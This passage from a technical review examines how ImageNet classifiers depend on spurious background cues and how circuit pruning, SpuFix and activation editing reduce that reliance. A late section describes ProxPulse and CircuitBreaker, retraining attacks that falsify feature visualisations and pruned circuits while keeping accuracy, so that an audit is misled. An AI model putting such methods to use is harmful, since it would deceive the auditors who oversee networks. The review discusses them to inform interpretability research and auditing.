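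Each channel is labeled spurious or core separately for each class. One channel, which probably responds to mountains, is spurious for Alpine ibex, ski and marmot but core for classes such as valley and volcano. In principle, the ibex circuit can drop this channel while the volcano circuit keeps it. But setting the channel to zero in the ibex circuit also lowers the volcano score, so the ibex circuit could become more accurate on ibexes in the mountains without relying any less on other spurious features.

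Neuhaus and colleagues looked for cues that appear in only some of a class's images. For each class, they applied principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which data vary, to the contributions of the last-layer channels. For hummingbirds, one of these directions corresponded to the feeder. Singla and colleagues had missed the feeder because their method ranks single channels by average contribution. Relevance scoring also uses an average, so an ordinary circuit may contain many of the common spurious features that Singla and colleagues found and fewer of the rarer ones, which certification is better suited to removing.

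If certification works by removing spurious channels, it should help most in networks that depend on them. Singla and colleagues tested 42 ImageNet models by adding random noise either to the object or to everything else. Transformers seemed to depend more on the surroundings than convolutional networks did, averaging 0.23 compared with 0.41 on a scale where higher values mean more reliance on the object. Yet certification barely changed the accuracy of the transformer ViT-B/16.

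This is weak evidence against the explanation Anani and colleagues prefer, because noise is an artificial test and other evidence doesn't show the same pattern. When Neuhaus and colleagues tested models on real photographs, a ViT-B trained only on ImageNet depended less on spurious features than a large convolutional network did.

### Background cues in ImageNet-A

While viewing tens of thousands of candidate photographs for ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that classifiers associated several background features with particular classes: feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels, wood with nails, dumpsters with garbage trucks, and leafy branches with white-headed capuchin monkeys. They formed these impressions by looking at mistakes and did not measure how often each association occurs.

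An association like this can cause two kinds of error. A classifier may fail to recognise a shovel on a beach because the usual snow is missing, or it may label a feeder "hummingbird" when there is no hummingbird. Circuit accuracy can reveal only the first kind. A shovel circuit that relied on snow would do badly on shovels photographed elsewhere, but the hummingbird circuit is tested only on images of hummingbirds, so its accuracy doesn't count false positives.

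Neuhaus and colleagues found photographs of bees on feeders that four ImageNet classifiers labelled "hummingbird". The bee circuit probably leaves out the feeder channel, so testing it on one of these photographs would lower the hummingbird score and might change the answer to "bee". Here, removing misleading evidence is the same as weakening a competing class. The new answer would be correct, but it wouldn't show whether the hummingbird circuit still contains the feeder channel.

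The certified circuits' 94% on ImageNet-A suggests that a missing background rarely stops them from giving the right answer, though weaker competition may be part of the reason. To find out which cues a circuit contains, a researcher needs photographs of each cue without the object.

Spurious ImageNet, a dataset by Neuhaus and colleagues, contains 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features. Two people checked that each photograph shows the feature without the object, such as graffiti without a freight car or eucalyptus without a koala. A researcher could run the koala circuit on the 75 eucalyptus photographs and count how often it classifies them as koalas. If certification removes spurious features, the certified circuit should make this mistake less often than the ordinary one. The error rates would be higher than in everyday use, because the dataset includes only photographs that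 at least two of four classifiers misclassified, but they could still be used to compare two circuits from the same network.

### Removing known spurious features

Neuhaus and colleagues also removed the features they had found, without retraining the network. Their method, SpuFix, writes the score for class $k$ as a constant plus a contribution $\alpha_l(x)$ from each principal component $l$. It then subtracts the positive contributions of the components that people had labelled as spurious, a set called $S_k$:

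$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\{\alpha_l(x),\,0\}$$

If a feeder contributes 6 of the 20 points in a hummingbird score, the corrected score is 14. Unlike a class circuit, this method can lower only the score of the class with the spurious feature, which makes it a cleaner test.

The table gives the results for several networks. The AUC is the chance that a real photograph of the class gets a higher probability for that class than a photograph showing only the cue. A perfect classifier would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.5.

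| Network | ImageNet accuracy, before and after | AUC, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 57.4%, 56.8% | 0.630, 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8%, 84.8% | 0.803, 0.819 |
| ViT-B | 81.1%, 81.1% | 0.850, 0.859 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1%, 87.1% | 0.882, 0.907 |
| ViT-B, first trained on a larger ImageNet | 86.0%, 85.9% | 0.917, 0.925 |

The large gain in the first row comes from the network in which Neuhaus and colleagues found the features. For the other networks, they searched for matching directions in the last layer. The gains there were much smaller, possibly because the matches were poor or because those networks also detect the same cues in other ways.

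Removing a class's own labelled spurious features left ordinary accuracy unchanged or slightly lower, so these networks can recognise nearly all ordinary photographs without them. Some of the adversarially trained ResNet-50's new errors were on classes such as "puck", where the object is often outside the cropped image and only the surroundings had supported the right answer. The contrast with the watch circuit's 26% gain is another reason to suspect that the gain came mainly from the effect on other classes.

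Retraining can further reduce dependence on spurious features. Singla and colleagues trained ResNet-50s while adding noise outside the object and penalising sensitivity to that region. With noise outside the object at test time, these networks reached 63.9% accuracy, compared with 52.0% for normally trained ones. Accuracy on images without noise was about the same, at 75.0% compared with 74.4%. Greater tolerance of noise alone wouldn't explain these results, because accuracy with noise on the object fell from 12.1% to 9.0%.

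These experiments date from 2022 and 2023. In 2026, De Moura Matos and colleagues improved biased networks by removing whole filters, although this worked only when the bias wasn't too strong.

Żukowska and colleagues removed a different kind of misleading cue, text added to a picture. They used OpenCLIP, a model that classifies a picture by comparing it with written class names and is easily misled by words in the picture. For each of 13 misleading words, they found a circuit by comparing pictures with and without the added text. They then averaged the change in activation that the text caused in each component of the circuit. On new pictures, they subtracted the part of each component's activation that pointed in the direction of its average change.

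| | Large text, before and after | Small text, before and after | Bezel-style text, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on pictures without added text | 57.0%, 55.8% | 57.1%, 55.7% | 57.1%, 49.9% |
| Accuracy on pictures with added text | 34.7%, 50.0% | 34.7%, 49.1% | 34.4%, 45.0% |
| Attacks that succeed | 39.1%, 2.8% | 39.4%, 1.6% | 39.5%, 3.1% |

The fall in successful attacks is partly due to selection, because the results are for settings that cut successful attacks by at least 90%. The accuracies are more informative. With large text, the intervention recovered 15 of the 22 points of accuracy lost to the attack, and it lowered accuracy on normal pictures by about one point. Random circuits of the same size didn't have this effect.

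This is good evidence that a circuit can carry misleading information and that suppressing it can help a full model under distribution shift. The rest of the model was still running, so the correct class had to score higher than every other class. But text is much easier to isolate than a background that has accompanied an object throughout training, because a researcher can add text to a picture and compare the two versions.

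Żukowska and colleagues try to exclude backgrounds from their class circuits. They paint over the object in the altered copy of each image but keep the background, so connections that carry only background information have the same values in both versions and drop out of the circuit. However, the excluded connections take their values from the altered copy, which in a shovel image still shows the surrounding snow. The snow can therefore still help the network classify the image as a shovel, even though the circuit contains no connections for snow. Testing the circuit on shovels without snow would measure how much of its accuracy depends on the snow.

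### How far to trust pictures of features

Anani et al., Singla and Feizi, and Neuhaus et al. all rely on visualisations to decide what a feature responds to. A single kind of visualisation can be ambiguous. For example, Singla and Feizi show a heatmap that covers both a cougar and some wires. They had to alter the image to increase the channel's activation before it was clear that the channel responded to the wires.

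Visualisations can also be manipulated. In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2026) changed what networks' channels appeared to respond to while lowering accuracy by less than 1%. Their attack, ProxPulse, retrains a network slightly so that images close to a chosen target strongly activate every channel in a layer. This changes both the photographs that activate a channel most and the artificial images generated to activate it. In a 2024 preprint with the same main title, they report that after an attack on AlexNet, most of the channels had the same top images but still ranked ordinary photographs in a similar order.

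Circuits found by pruning were fairly robust to this attack, so Nanfack and colleagues designed a second one, CircuitBreaker, to change the circuits themselves. It lowers the scores of the parts that originally ranked highest while preserving the behaviour of the channel the circuit is meant to explain. The correlation between the scores before and after the attack fell from nearly perfect to about 0.6.

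Both attacks require someone to retrain the network on purpose, so they give no reason to think that the pictures of the watch channels are false. They matter more to an auditor who receives a network from a company with something to hide. But they also show that a channel's top images can change completely while its behaviour on most photographs hardly changes. A channel whose top images show wrists may respond mostly to something else, so labels based on those images need support from experiments that change the channel's activation.

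### Testing whether a spurious channel causes a failure

Suppose a shovel circuit works on snow but fails on sand. To show that the snow channel is responsible, a researcher could do the following:

1. Use software to place the same shovels on snow and on sand, and keep the pairs on which the circuit is right on snow and wrong on sand.
2. Run the circuit on the sand picture, but give the snow channel the activation it had on the snow picture.
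3. Count how often the answer changes back to "shovel".
4. Repeat this with other channels of similar relevance, as a control.

If restoring the snow channel corrects many more answers than restoring the others, the circuit fails on sand because it depends on snow.

Removing the snow channel would not be a good test. Suppose the shovel score is twice the blade channel plus twice the snow channel, and "broom" always scores 8. On snow, with the blade channel at 3 and the snow channel at 4, the shovel scores 14 and wins. On sand, the snow channel is at 0, so the shovel scores 6 and loses. Removing the snow channel doesn't change this result, because the channel is already at 0. Removing a channel can correct an error only if the channel is active and favours the wrong answer, as a hand channel might when it supports "band aid" on a photograph of a watch.

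For that kind of error, the researcher should set the hand channel to zero and check whether the answer changes to "digital watch", again zeroing other channels as a control. They should also run the altered circuit on photographs of plasters. If it now labels those as watches, removing the channel has only replaced one error with another.

A similar experiment could test Anani and colleagues' explanation for their results. People would label each abstained channel as core or spurious for its class, without knowing what certification had decided about it. The researcher would then make two versions of the ordinary circuit, one without the channels labeled spurious and one without those labeled core, and test both on ImageNet-A and on photographs of other classes. If spurious channels explain the improvement, removing them should produce most of the gain without adding false alarms. If removing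 the core channels helps just as much, the improvement must have another cause.
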